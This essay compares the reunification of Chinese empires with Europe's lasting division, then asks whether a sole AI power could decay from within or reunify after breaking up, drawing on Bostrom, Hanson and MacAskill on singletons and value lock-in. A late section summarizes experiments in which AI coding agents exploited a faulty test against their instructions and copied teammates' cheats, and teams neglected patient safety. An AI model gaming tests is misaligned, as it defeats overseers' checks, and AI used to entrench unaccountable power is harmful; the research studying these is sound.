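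They tested the idea by dividing the world's land into 65,641 hexagons, each about a day's walk from center to corner. Every hexagon starts as an independent state in 1000 BC, and the simulation runs in five-year steps to AD 1500. Fertile hexagons fight more often, because they are worth taking. If *Y*ᵢ and *Y*ⱼ are the total farm output of two states at war, state *i* wins the disputed hexagon with probability:

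*Y*ᵢ / [(*Y*ᵢ + *Y*ⱼ) × (1 + *d*)]

*d* measures how difficult the terrain or climate makes conquest. A state with three times its rival's output wins 75% of wars on easy land (*d* = 0) but only 25% on rugged land (*d* = 2), where two-thirds of wars end with neither side gaining anything. Each conquest adds to the winner's output, which improves its chances in the next war. Border hexagons can also secede, especially from large states and on difficult land.

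The researchers ran the simulation thirty times for each setting. They measured unity by adding up the squares of each state's share of the region, so that one state scores 1 and ten equal states score 0.1. With the standard settings, China's average passed 0.5 around AD 500 and approached 1 by 1500, while Europe's was still only about 0.2. They then removed the geographical differences in turn:

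| Obstacles to conquest | Farm output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Terrain, climate and sea | Varies by place | China unites; Europe stays divided |
| Terrain and sea | Varies by place | China still unites sooner; Europe becomes less divided than before |
| None | Varies by place | China unites first; Europe follows a few centuries later |
| Terrain, climate and sea | Same everywhere | Almost the same as the first row |
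| None | Same everywhere | China and Europe unite at a similar pace |

Either the obstacles or the uneven distribution of good land is enough to make China unite sooner. But Europe also unites without obstacles, so only the obstacles keep it divided in these runs. However, the chance of secession in the model depends on the difficulty of the land, so removing all obstacles makes secession impossible as well as making conquest easier.

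The north China plain could support one state far stronger than all the others. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues suggest that weaker Chinese states had reason to join the strongest ("bandwagoning"), whereas European states could form alliances against it ("balancing"). After the Han, for example, the southern kingdoms of Wu and Shu held out against the northern kingdom of Wei only until the north recovered its strength. The simulated states do not form alliances, however, so this part of the argument rests on historical examples.

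The standard simulation shows how China could unite once, but not why it did so repeatedly. In an extension, Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues added random crises that break up states, and started from a map of AD 250. The simulated Roman Empire never returned after it collapsed, while every Chinese collapse led to another period of consolidation. In another run, they divided China into seven states and gave Europe an empire the size of Charlemagne's, but China still ended up more united than Europe.

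These runs are the most direct evidence that geography favors reunification, but the standard model also wrongly produced large states in other regions. It produced them throughout sub-Saharan Africa, where few lasted long before 1500, and in Argentina and the eastern United States, where there were none. The researchers could correct this by adding tropical disease and the slow spread of maize. These additions are sensible, but the need for them shows that fertile, open land is not enough by itself. Geography also changed very little over two thousand years, so it cannot explain why long divisions stopped after the thirteenth century.

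### The idea of unity and the means to govern

Chen and Ma combine geography with two things that did change: direct rule through appointed officials and a belief that only one ruler could be legitimate. Their data cover 134 regimes and 2,471 wars between 221 BC and 1911. Of the wars, 990 were between farming and nomad regimes, 789 were between farming regimes, and 692 were rebellions.

In the long run, wars with nomads led to fewer and larger farming regimes but had no clear effect on the number of nomad regimes. In a 2022 version of their paper, Chen and Ma concluded that rebellions also strengthened unity, while wars between farming states entrenched division. In the 2023 version, those effects appear only during periods when China was already divided.

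Part of the main result follows from how Chen and Ma classify regimes. They count a nomad regime as a farming one once it moves its capital south of the Great Wall. A successful nomad conquest, such as the Yuan's, can therefore turn several farming regimes into one large one by definition. They report similar results when they leave out the main periods affected, so the definition is unlikely to explain everything.

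To measure the belief in unity, Chen and Ma counted the character *tong* ("unite") in the chronicles of emperors in the official histories. It averaged a little over 1.5 per thousand characters between 900 and 1644, with a peak of about 3. The word for "emperor" averaged 1.36 per thousand over the whole period from 221 BC. The use of *tong* rose sharply between 900 and 1300, when the Song, the Liao, the Jurchen and the Mongols competed for supremacy. Chen and Ma found no long-run relationship between the frequency of *tong* and warfare.

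This is weak evidence about what people believed. Chen and Ma searched a modern Chinese version of the histories, and modern Chinese also uses the character in ordinary words for ruling and commanding. The histories were also written by officials whose dynasties based their legitimacy on unity. An increase in the character's use during a period of division might mean that people cared more about unity, or only that more rulers were claiming it.

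The behavior of foreign conquerors is more convincing evidence. Emperor Xiaowen (471–499), whose Xianbei people had conquered northern China from the steppe, ordered his nobles to adopt Chinese customs. The Mongols took the name of their dynasty, Yuan, from a Chinese classic. When a Chinese rebel called the Manchus barbarians in the eighteenth century, the Yongzheng emperor, himself a Manchu, replied that they had united a vast territory. These rulers could have governed China as a foreign possession, but they found it useful to claim the Chinese throne.

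*China Was Never an Empire of the Mind*, Tanner Greer's essay on Scholar's Stage, argues that the ideal of unity could not have been enough to reunify China. Medieval Europeans also believed in a universal empire, and there was a Holy Roman Emperor until 1806. But western Europe lost the ability to tax and administer large territories. In China the central government fell, but local administration survived well enough for the next conqueror to use it. Each period of unity also strengthened the connections between regions, which made the next unification easier.

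According to Greer, each major period of division was shorter than the one before. This holds only if the Song's conquest of most of the Chinese heartland by 979 counts as unification. Otherwise, the division after the Tang lasted about as long as the one after the Han.

The surviving administration also gave local elites a reason to want an empire back. Greer quotes the historian Mark Edward Lewis, who describes how powerful families under the Han studied a shared set of texts to win state office, which brought them income and status. When the dynasty fell, those families still had the education and the ambition to serve another. Later dynasties strengthened the tie between local elites and the state through the civil service examinations. Ko and colleagues accept that the examinations help to explain why divisions became shorter, a trend their own model cannot explain.

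### Rome

Rome is a hard case for every account because it built a lasting empire in a region where they all predict division. It began far from the steppe, in a peninsula behind the Alps, and had enemies on several sides. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues tried to reproduce its empire in simulations. Making the land around the Mediterranean more productive led to only slightly larger states, and giving Rome a military advantage did not produce an empire either. The two changes together produced Mediterranean empires, but these rarely extended beyond the Alps.

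Several scholars, including the historian Walter Scheidel, attribute Rome's rise to special conditions. The city was on the edge of the older state system of the eastern Mediterranean, it could absorb its Italian neighbors as allies, and the sea later connected its conquests. Scheidel also observes that the states that followed Rome were fairly equal in strength. If this is right, Rome's rise is harder to explain than the failure to restore its empire, because Rome needed an unusual combination of advantages and its successors were too evenly matched for any of them to gain the same lead.

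Ko and colleagues attribute the fall of the western Roman empire to enemies who grew stronger on several fronts. Their account also works well for the eastern empire. Justinian (527–565) reconquered Italy and North Africa, but in the seventh century his successors faced the Avars and Persians, and then the Arabs. The account works less well for the empire of Charlemagne (768–814). His grandsons divided it in 843 after fighting one another, about half a century before the Magyars invaded western Europe, and inheritance did more than foreign attack to cause that partition. The number of European states also kept rising after 1100, when outside threats had receded. Ko and colleagues answer that the earlier division had allowed independent cities and a powerful Catholic Church to develop, and that these then resisted any new empire.

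The eastern empire is harder to explain on the administrative account. It kept professional officials, regular taxes and a firm belief that it was the Roman Empire, yet after Justinian it never came close to reuniting Roman territory. The imperial ideal and the administration together were therefore not enough to restore unity against strong enemies on several fronts.

### The long division after the Han

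China was divided from 220 to 589, apart from a brief union under the Jin, even though it had most of the supposed advantages. It still had the plain and the nomads, and its scholars had the memory of the Han and the texts that described one ruler under Heaven.

The steppe account fits this period especially poorly. Ko and colleagues estimate that an attack reduces unity in the same decade and increases it in the next. But after nomads and other frontier peoples overran the north in the early fourth century, reunification took more than 250 years. The attackers settled inside the Great Wall and founded competing states, so there was no longer a clear frontier with a united China on one side.

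Geography only partly explains the difference. The Former Qin had united the north by 376, but it invaded the south in 383, lost at the Fei River and soon collapsed. Controlling the northern plain therefore did not guarantee victory, and the Yangtze was a serious barrier for armies that relied on cavalry. If the Former Qin had won, the division might have ended two centuries earlier.

The successful attempt followed a long period of state-building. The Northern Wei, Xiaowen's dynasty, reunited the north in 439. From 485 it allotted land to registered households and taxed them accordingly. The north split again in 534, but the states that followed kept much of this system, and one of them conquered the other in 577. The Sui took over that state in 581 and conquered the south in 589. In this case, administration seems to have turned a geographical advantage into a lasting military one. This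 fits Greer's argument, except that northern rulers had to rebuild much of the administration rather than simply inherit it.

### From 1911 to 1949

The period after the last dynasty is the best test of whether unity needed a threat from the steppe, because the Qing had ended that threat in the 1750s. After the revolution of 1911 and the death of President Yuan Shikai in 1916, generals divided the country among themselves. The Nationalists marched north from Guangzhou in 1926 and nominally unified the country in 1928, but many of the generals kept their armies. Japan occupied Manchuria in 1931 and much of eastern China after 1937. The Communists had defeated the Nationalists on the mainland by 1949 but did not gain control of Taiwan.

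China was thus reunified, apart from Taiwan and a few other territories, in less than forty years and without a nomadic threat. Japan does not fit the steppe account well as a substitute for the nomads, because it attacked from the sea as well as from the north, and in Ko and colleagues' model threats from several directions favor division. Railways and modern weapons may have changed that by letting one government send forces to distant frontiers. The model can represent this with a lower *β*, but its explanation of unity then has little to do with the steppe.

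The geographical account fits the Communist victory better. The Communists won the decisive campaigns of 1948 and early 1949 in Manchuria and on the north China plain before crossing the Yangtze. The Nationalists' earlier unification from the far south is a partial exception, since it was shallow.

The belief in a single China also mattered. Greer notes that historians of the period treat wars between Chinese generals differently from the war with Japan, although a general's troops often spoke a different language from the people whose land they occupied. Most of the generals fought over who should govern China rather than to found separate countries. Capturing the central government also had practical value, even when it controlled little territory, because foreign powers recognized whoever held Beijing as the government of the whole country and released surplus customs revenue to it.

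### What each account requires

| Account | Conditions for unity to return |
|---|---|
| One-sided threat | A strong outside enemy on one frontier, safety on the others, and a defense too expensive for a smaller state |
| Mirror empires | An outside enemy that grows stronger as the farming state grows |
| Fractured land | One core region that can outproduce the rest, with few barriers to conquest |
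| Ideal and administration | Elites who regard division as temporary, and a system of government that a conqueror can take over or rebuild |

Both steppe explanations depend on an outside enemy, which a power with no rivals anywhere would not have. The steppe threat was probably more important for creating large Chinese states than for keeping or restoring them. The Qing held China together for about 150 years after that threat ended, and the Communists reunited the mainland without it.

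The other conditions seem to depend on one another. In Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues' simulation, a conquered hexagon immediately adds its full output to the winner's strength. In practice, a conqueror gains that strength only by taxing the land and recruiting its people, which requires officials and records. Without that administration, a larger territory can cost more to hold than it yields, and winning one war does little to help the conqueror win the next.

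## Whether a sole AI power could decay from within

Unified empires decayed from within through births, offices, taxes and armies. A power that runs on AI might have its own version of each, or do without some.

### The singleton

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its territory, including taxation. A world government would not qualify if independent space colonies existed within reach of Earth. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could qualify, as could a moral code that enough people followed and enforced on the rest.

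A singleton can by definition prevent every internal threat, so a power that fell to a revolt would not have been one. The Tang had no equal in its region in 750, but five years later it could not stop its general An Lushan from rebelling. A sole AI power would also start out safe only from outsiders, and it is not clear whether it could make itself equally safe from its own members and subjects.

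Bostrom thinks a singleton might decay from within, though it "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it stop internal challenges before they grow. He also points out that it would have no neighboring states to compete with or learn from. When an ordinary state stagnates, other states may overtake or invade it, its people may leave, and foreign inventions and examples may help it to reform.

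A sole AI power could take three forms, which differ in how closely they resemble an empire. A single agent is one AI system with one set of goals, however many machines it runs on. A collective is a group of AI instances (separately running copies of one or more models) that act together. A human regime is a ruler or ruling group whose army and administration consist mostly of AI.

### The argument from empires

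The later history of the Ming and the Qing suggests an argument with five premises:

1. People with a claim on the state's income multiply, and the center cannot stop them.
2. They compete for a number of positions that does not grow with them.
3. The cost of upkeep outgrows income.
4. Unpaid or disloyal forces let a revolt succeed.
5. Reform comes too late.

If all five hold, the center loses control. They hold to different degrees for each form of AI power:

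| Premise | Single agent | Collective | Human regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimants multiply unchecked | Unlikely, since it decides on every copy | Possible if instances can copy themselves | Slow among people; AI copies need an order |
| Positions are fixed | Hardly applies | Applies if instances want power for themselves | Likely |
| Upkeep outgrows income | Possible through error | Possible, and could be very fast | Possible |
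| Forces are disloyal | Only if its parts come to want different things | Possible | Depends on who can give the AI orders |
| Reform comes too late | Depends on whether it notices its own faults | Possible if no instance is responsible for the whole | Likely if the ruler hears no criticism |

The argument is strongest for a human regime and weakest for a single agent. But an empire did not need all five weaknesses to fall. The Sui fell while its granaries were full and before a surplus of claimants could build up. A sole AI power could likewise avoid overpopulation and bankruptcy but still fall because its forces stopped obeying.

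### Copies and births

Millions of Chinese couples, not the emperor, decided how many children to have. Their sons became taxpayers or examination candidates some twenty years later, regardless of what the treasury could afford by then. Copying an AI system requires a command and a machine to run the copy, so whoever controls the machines can count the copies and refuse to run more. An AI power should therefore find it much easier to limit its population than any emperor did.

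The opposite case starts from the speed of copying. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) imagines "uploads", computer models of particular human brains that behave like the originals. An upload deciding whether to make a copy would, like a parent deciding whether to have a child, weigh the cost, the life the copy could lead and the pleasure of its company. But the copy needs no upbringing and can start work at once, so the upload population could grow as fast as factories could build hardware for it, as long as someone paid.

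Hanson's example is a contract lawyer who doesn't mind whether more people like her exist. Someone offers to lend a copy of her the money to buy its hardware. She agrees if the copy could repay the loan and still earn enough to find life worth living. With invented numbers, suppose that contract lawyers earn 100 a year, a copy needs 20 to live on and the loan costs 10 a year. Another copy is worth making at any wage above 30, so copying continues until the wage falls to about 30. Most lawyers may find the idea repugnant, but that makes little difference if a few accept it. Eventually, a large share of all contract lawyers could be copies of one person. Over many generations, minds that like to copy themselves would also outnumber those that don't.

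*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) extends the argument to AI systems and suggests that their population could double in days or less. Average incomes have risen for two centuries only because the economy grew faster than the population. Fast copying would make the population grow faster than the economy, and average incomes would fall. A government that guaranteed every copy an income would soon go bankrupt. Suppose it starts with enough revenue to support a thousand times the present number of copies, and its revenue doubles every year. If the number of copies doubles every month, the money runs short in about eleven months.

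These predictions depend on copies being free to copy themselves, and Hanson and Bostrom both describe ways to prevent this. Hanson expects some families of copies to decide jointly whether to make more, so that no member can add to the family alone. Bostrom argues that a singleton could tax some kinds of agent more heavily than others and ban the most dangerous kinds. This is easier for a singleton, which has no rivals, than for a local power, which would lose ground to less scrupulous ones.

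The main threat to a limit on copies is evasion. Hanson warns that thieves who obtained one copy of an upload could run millions of illicit ones. They would need hardware hidden from the authorities, and a power that owned every data center could make such hardware very difficult to obtain. But the Ming registers failed because local officials and landowners gained from falsifying them, and the limit would face the same pressure if the managers of the machines, human or artificial, benefited from unrecorded copies.

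A single agent would create too many copies only by mistake, because it makes every copying decision and pays for every copy. A collective is at greater risk. If each instance may start helpers for its own task while the group pays for the hardware, each will tend to start too many. In a human regime, AI copies are equipment and have no claim on the treasury unless the law gives them one. The claimants are people, whose numbers grow no faster than they did under the Ming.

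### Positions around an AI regime

Elite overproduction requires people who want a position for themselves or their families. Copies of an AI that all wanted the same result would not care which of them held a post. Copies with separate goals might care, because the one that allocated computing time or spoke for the group could favor its own projects. Hanson expects the copies in some families to be very loyal to one another and those in others to fight constantly.

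Human elites around an AI regime could compete much as courtiers did. If AI did the work of soldiers, judges and tax officials, the regime would need far fewer people in those posts, but at first just as many families would expect to fill them. This would resemble what happened when China abolished its civil service examinations in 1905. Authority over the AI would be the most valuable position, and it might be impossible to divide, because only one faction can have the final say over the army.

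On the other hand, disappointed elites were dangerous to empires because empires needed them. Zeng Guofan could save the Qing, and might have replaced it, because the court had to let him raise his own army. Failed candidates in a state that ran on AI might be more numerous and angrier than those of the 1840s but have no troops, no taxes to withhold and no administrative skills the ruler needed. The Political Stress Index could therefore rise very high without much risk of revolt. The more serious danger would come from the few people with access to the AI, and their number has no obvious connection to the number of aspirants.

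Longer lives would also change the competition for power. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that death has been a natural limit on every system of power, and that advanced technology could remove that limit by extending human life indefinitely or copying minds into computers. A ruler who never died would cause no succession crisis, which was a common trigger of breakdown in empires. But princes and ministers who might once have waited for him to die would have to remove him or give up on replacing him.

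### Upkeep with and without a limit

Turchin and Korotayev's equations show the effect of limiting population. In the earlier example, where the land can support 100 million people, reserves grow as long as the population stays below 75 million. The table shows what happens if a government holds the population at a fixed level. For an AI power, "people" would be the copies of the AI that are running, "land" would be chips and electricity, and "bushels" would be whatever the copies produce.

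| Population limit (millions) | Revenue (million bushels a year) | Spending | Yearly balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 23.4 | 9.4 | +14.1 |
| 60 | 24.0 | 15.0 | +9.0 |
| 74 | 19.2 | 18.5 | +0.7 |
| 76 | 18.2 | 19.0 | −0.8 |
| 90 | 9.0 | 22.5 | −13.5 |

At any population limit below 75 million, the treasury's reserves grow every year. In the equations, these reserves eventually suppress all internal war, so the secular cycle does not occur. The yearly surplus is largest at 37.5 million, half the critical level. A limit of 74 million leaves almost no margin. If spending per person rose from 0.25 to 0.27 bushels, the critical level would fall to 73 million and a population of 74 million would produce a deficit.

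Without a limit, faster growth shortens the sequence. In the original example, with growth of up to 2% a year, the reserves ran out after 231 years. At 100% a year, they run out after about 4.6 years. The 100% is a continuous rate, at which an uncrowded population doubles every eight months. With one doubling a year, the reserves last 6.7 years. If copies could double every five days, as Bostrom's estimate allows, the reserves would run out in just over a month.

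Rapid growth also keeps the state from saving much. At 2% growth a year, reserves peak at 1,296 million bushels, enough for 69 years of spending at that date's rate. At 100% growth, they peak at 26 million, enough for about 17 months, because the population passes quickly through the stage when it produces a surplus. The first deficit comes after two and a half years, and the treasury is empty about two years later. That would be too little time for a Ming land survey, but it might be ample for a government that could count its copies every hour and shut some down. Speed therefore causes collapse only if the population grows faster than the government can respond.

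Chips and power stations can also multiply, while Qing farmland hardly increased. If capacity grew as fast as the number of copies, the AI power could stay below three-quarters of capacity indefinitely. Bostrom argues that freely made copies would outrun any growth in capacity, but his argument applies mainly to a collective that cannot control its members. Keeping below three-quarters would not prevent other kinds of overspending. The Ming spent millions of taels on wars unrelated to crowding, and an AI power could waste resources on the same scale.

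### Forces that cannot rebel

The warlords of the late Han, An Lushan, and the soldiers at Wuchang in 1911 all turned their weapons on the states that had armed them. An army that could not want to disobey would remove this danger. The main argument that AI could make a regime permanent depends on such an army.

MacAskill takes the core of the argument from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Suppose one power dominates the world and wants its constitution to last. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and gives the AGI the goal of enforcing it. It builds every military and police system to obey the constitution, to consult the AGI in doubtful cases, and to stop anyone from building forces that would not obey. It stores copies of the AGI in several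 places so that no accident can destroy them all. The working versions will change as they learn, so the power reloads the original from time to time to check that they still have the same goals. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the American Constitution means, instead of leaving the question to the Supreme Court.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call a feature of society "locked in" from a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. This does not require a particular government to survive. MacAskill notes that a society could be locked into a narrow range of paths that themselves rise and fall, such as booms and busts. Late imperial China was a little like this, since emperors ruled it for more than six centuries after the Mongol conquest, although the Yuan, the Ming and the Qing all fell.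 An AI power could similarly lock in its values or form of government while successive rulers lost control. MacAskill is more concerned with whether values last than with the fate of any regime.

MacAskill describes two further ways to guarantee loyalty. If the technology had existed, Stalin could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself or with close imitations trained to act like him. A later regime could also design its citizens. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems with desires chosen by their makers, so a dictator might not need secret police because nobody would ever wish to rebel.

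Past dictatorships are some evidence that these technologies would matter. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2005), observed that the main totalitarian regimes did not last very long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China let people live more normal lives after Mao died. If these regimes softened because their leaders died, a regime whose leader did not die would lack the main source of relief. But two cases cannot establish this, and Soviet Communism lost power in 1991 without the death of a dictator.

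Caplan (Econlib, 2008) put the chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand at 5%. This figure, which he says is a guess, combines the chance that such a government arises with the chance that it endures. If it had a 20% chance of arising, for example, a government that did arise would have a 25% chance of lasting that long. So a reader could accept Caplan's low figure and still think a world dictatorship, once established, would be fairly stable.

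Hanson rejects the idea that immortality makes values stable. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a reply to MacAskill's 2022 book, he points out that nations, cities and firms can live indefinitely but often change their values greatly. People change theirs within a lifetime, and programmers change what software does even though it never dies of old age. He thinks MacAskill has to assume a power that somehow keeps its values fixed and also takes over the world. The only scenario he sees as coming close is a single AI improving itself so fast that it leaves everyone else behind, which he considers unlikely.

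This is a good objection to relying on immortality alone. It is weaker against regular comparison with a stored original, because no city or firm has been able to consult an exact copy of its founder. But the stored AGI knows nothing of what has happened since its makers saved it. If the working versions have to explain the new world to it, they can influence its verdict. Without an explanation, it may reject sensible adaptations or fail to recognize a betrayal.

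Stalin rose by destroying his colleagues. A copy of him that also wanted power for itself would have good reason to distrust the other copies, since each would be as ruthless as he was and know exactly how he thought. The scheme works only if the copies want the regime to survive more than they want to lead it. Copies of an agent with an impersonal goal might meet that condition, but copies of most human dictators would not.

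Obedient AI forces would remove the danger of mutiny for a human regime, but they would also concentrate power in whoever gives them orders. A minister who gained control of an AI army would not have to persuade thousands of soldiers to follow him, as an emperor's general did. Large popular revolts would become less likely, but palace coups might become easier.

### Experiments on groups of AI agents

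Whether many copies of a model would act as one is partly an empirical question, and researchers have begun to test it on a small scale. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six leading models. The agents had to write short programs, but one of the tests that checked each program was faulty, so correct code failed it. An agent could respond honestly, by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or dishonestly, by exploiting the fault to pass, which the instructions forbade.

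In most of the experiments, agents could see a record of what their teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. The results below come from several experiments:

| What the agents had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, as they worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, which an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

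Within each comparison, the models and the rule against cheating stayed the same, while the agents' evidence about what the group would accept changed. Even without an example to follow, 33% of agents cheated in the first round in teams whose record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When agents working alone received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

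Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on the same problem for five rounds and saw the latest code of six neighbors, without any label. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. The share was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbor and 2% among the others. Some of the cheating may not have been imitation, because in another experiment agents also cheated more after seeing honest teammates fail. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12%.

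These results count against the idea that identical copies will behave identically. A collective could begin with honest instances and become dishonest because of what a few of them got away with. The closest parallel in Chinese history is Zhang Juzheng's land survey rather than a rebellion. Magistrates used shortened measuring rods, which inflated the acreage they reported, so the government got the figure it was checking for but not the true area of the land.

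But the cheating did not always last. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. The effect largely vanished when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. An AI power could therefore restart instances that had picked up bad habits, which no emperor could do with his officials. Results also varied by model, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

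A group can also fail without any member breaking a rule. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500. The test set had 28 sepsis cases among 100 patients. Treating only 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the first goal, would cost an average of $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to sacrifice one goal or the other.

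Teams of agents missed more sepsis cases than single agents did, and the gap was largest with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study. The share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams with that model, 36 points lower with Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, and only about 5 and 1 with two less capable models. On another task, however, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer stayed within its own part of the work. Agents in teams were less likely to test whether the finished program was safe, and those that noticed a problem more often ignored it or treated it as someone else's job.

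The remedy that worked was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and give one agent the authority to fix any part of it. A group chat and mutual review did not reliably help. This suggests that the problem was how the teams divided the work. A county magistrate who met his tax quota while the dykes decayed was in a similar position to these agents, but an AI power could reorganize its administration much faster than the Ming could.

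These experiments are weak evidence about a polity. The agents owned nothing, could not copy themselves and had no positions to compete for, so the experiments leave out most of what drives a secular cycle. Five rounds of programming are also too few to show whether a deficit would accumulate, loyalty would erode over years, or a group would correct itself given time. The researchers built a conflict into each task, through a faulty test or two incompatible goals, to see how agents would respond. A real administration would face such conflicts less regularly but with far more at stake. A power that had overcome every rival would also presumably coordinate its instances better than these teams did, or it would not have won. The experiments do show that putting many copies of one model together does not automatically produce a single agent, so a collective has to be designed for unity.

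### Decay without collapse

MacAskill expects a dominant AI power to make fewer mistakes than past governments. It could predict and prepare for floods, droughts and epidemics. Once a society had discovered nearly everything, new inventions would no longer destabilize it either. In past empires, reform often came too late because the court did not know how bad things were, as when the Qianlong emperor relied on inflated figures for his grain reserves. A ruler with millions of AI auditors should learn of problems sooner, provided the auditors report what they find rather than what will satisfy whoever checks their reports.

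Hanson is less optimistic because he sees decay in many systems that have nothing to do with population or food. *Will World Government Rot?* describes how software decays. A large program starts as separate parts that programmers can change independently. Programmers then make hasty changes to support new features and hardware, and these changes tie the parts together. Each later change takes more work because it affects more of the program. Programmers can restructure the code to regain some flexibility, but eventually they usually discard it and start again. Hanson finds a similar process in legal systems, though the emperor Justinian once managed to simplify Rome's, and he cites Turchin and Nefedov on the decay of empires.

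According to research he cites, old firms are no more likely to fail in a given year than young ones, but they grow more slowly. An organization can therefore decay, in the sense of getting worse at its work, without becoming more likely to fail. If AI powers resembled firms in this respect, a regime's age would be a poor guide to when it would fall but a good guide to how well it governed.

In *What Makes Stuff Rot?*, Hanson suggests that competition usually hides this problem. Individual species, firms and programs decline, but better ones replace them, so the whole field improves. An institution that covers the entire world would have no rivals to keep it efficient or to replace it. If it also suppressed dissent, it might last a very long time despite severe decay.

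The analogy with software has limits. Code becomes hard to change because its surroundings keep changing and no programmer understands all of it, not because it wears out. An AI might understand its whole administration and be able to rewrite it with little effort, and if MacAskill is right about the end of new inventions, it would have less to adapt to. Hanson treats the question as open and asks whether keeping global institutions simple, with few connections between their parts, would be enough to prevent decay. But rewriting a government's rules is riskier than rewriting a spreadsheet program, and a regime that has made its constitution impossible to alter cannot replace it when it stops working.

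Minds, like institutions, may decay. Hanson notes that uploads might go mad, or gradually lose the ability to learn, after a few hundred or thousand years of experience. A mind that ran a thousand times faster than a human brain would have that much experience within a year. An immortal dictator could restore a younger backup of himself, but the backup would depend on advisers to learn what had happened in the intervening years.

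Bostrom describes the same conflict between safety and change. Exact copying can eliminate random errors, but AI systems also change as they learn, acquire new abilities and combine in new ways, and nobody can foresee all the results. To exclude every dangerous variant, a power might have to ban experiments and social reorganization. Bostrom calls such a world fossilized and thinks it undesirable. It would also be unable to reform, because a reform is a social reorganization that somebody has to try first. Bostrom would rather let a singleton allow new things and step in when they turn out badly, but this again requires it to notice the problem in time.

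A regime could begin with imperfect security and improve it over time. MacAskill imagines leaders who are safe for 10 years and use that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Ten such stages would last 10,230 years. If each stage had a 95% chance of success (an invented figure), the chance of completing all ten would be about 60%, and it would fall towards zero as more stages were added. If the chance of failure instead started at 5% and halved at every stage, the regime would have about a 90% chance of lasting forever. Longer stages are therefore not enough unless the risk in each stage also keeps falling quickly.

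In Scheffer and colleagues' study, the risk that a pre-modern state would end rose with its age and then levelled off. Those states could not copy their officials, consult a stored copy of their founder or design their subjects, so their record does not rule out that an AI power could escape decay. It does suggest that holding power for a century or two does not by itself make a regime safer. It also suggests that the new technologies would have to reverse a trend that defeating every rival did not reverse for the Tang or the Ming.

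## Whether unity would return after a sole AI power broke up

If a sole AI power lost control, its successors would be AI systems, groups of instances or human factions, each holding some of the machines. Most writers on AI and world dominance discuss how one of today's powers might get ahead of the others, not what the successors to a dominant power would do. Their arguments only partly apply here, because the successors would begin with much the same technology.

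### Four outcomes

| Outcome | What happens | Nearest historical case |
|---|---|---|
| Quick reunification | One successor soon defeats or absorbs the rest | The Qing takeover of Ming China, 1644–1662 |
| Lasting division | Several successors survive, and none can absorb the others | Western Europe after Rome |
| Mutual destruction | War leaves nobody able to rule the region | None in China |
| Settlement by agreement | The successors negotiate a common government or a permanent border | The treaty of 1004 between the Song and the Liao, which kept both states |

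A divided region may later unite by treaty or destroy itself. Chinese civil wars killed tens of millions of people but always left farmers and rulers to tax them. The successors of an AI power might have weapons that could destroy both. Bostrom lists arms races that could end in extinction among the problems a singleton would solve, and adds that they are costly even without a war.

### The Chinese conditions

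A sole AI power has no outside enemy by definition, so the two explanations of Chinese unity based on threats from the steppe do not apply. In Ko and colleagues' model, a continent that nobody attacks needs no army. One state would then be as financially viable as two, so the model gives no reason to expect one outcome over the other. The successors would threaten one another, but mutual threats among Chinese states did not prevent divisions that lasted for centuries.

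The successor with the most chips and electricity would be in the position of the north China plain. A large lead in computing power might help it in war as much as a large lead in farm output does in Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues' simulation. But chip production depends on machines and skills from many countries, so a successor could hold most of the working chips and be unable to replace them, whereas a farming state could feed itself from its own fields. Data centers are also easier to destroy than farmland. And if the old power had stored copies of its AI in several places to survive accidents, as MacAskill's scheme for a lasting constitution requires, each successor might inherit a complete copy, which would make the successors more equal.

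Copies of one AI that all wanted the same result in the world would have little reason to stay apart once they could communicate. But they would probably not have split unless an accident or rival human owners had separated them, so a break-up is some evidence that their goals had diverged. Shulman suggests preventing such divergence among emulations (the "uploads" of Hanson's argument) by starting copies with the loyalties of a tested original and having them agree to be deleted after a limited time, before their values can change. A successor that kept a saved original could restore the old loyalties, but only in the machines it controlled.

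AI systems could also share an ideal of unity, as Chinese warlords did, with each wanting to be the sole ruler. That would make war, and therefore reunification, more likely.

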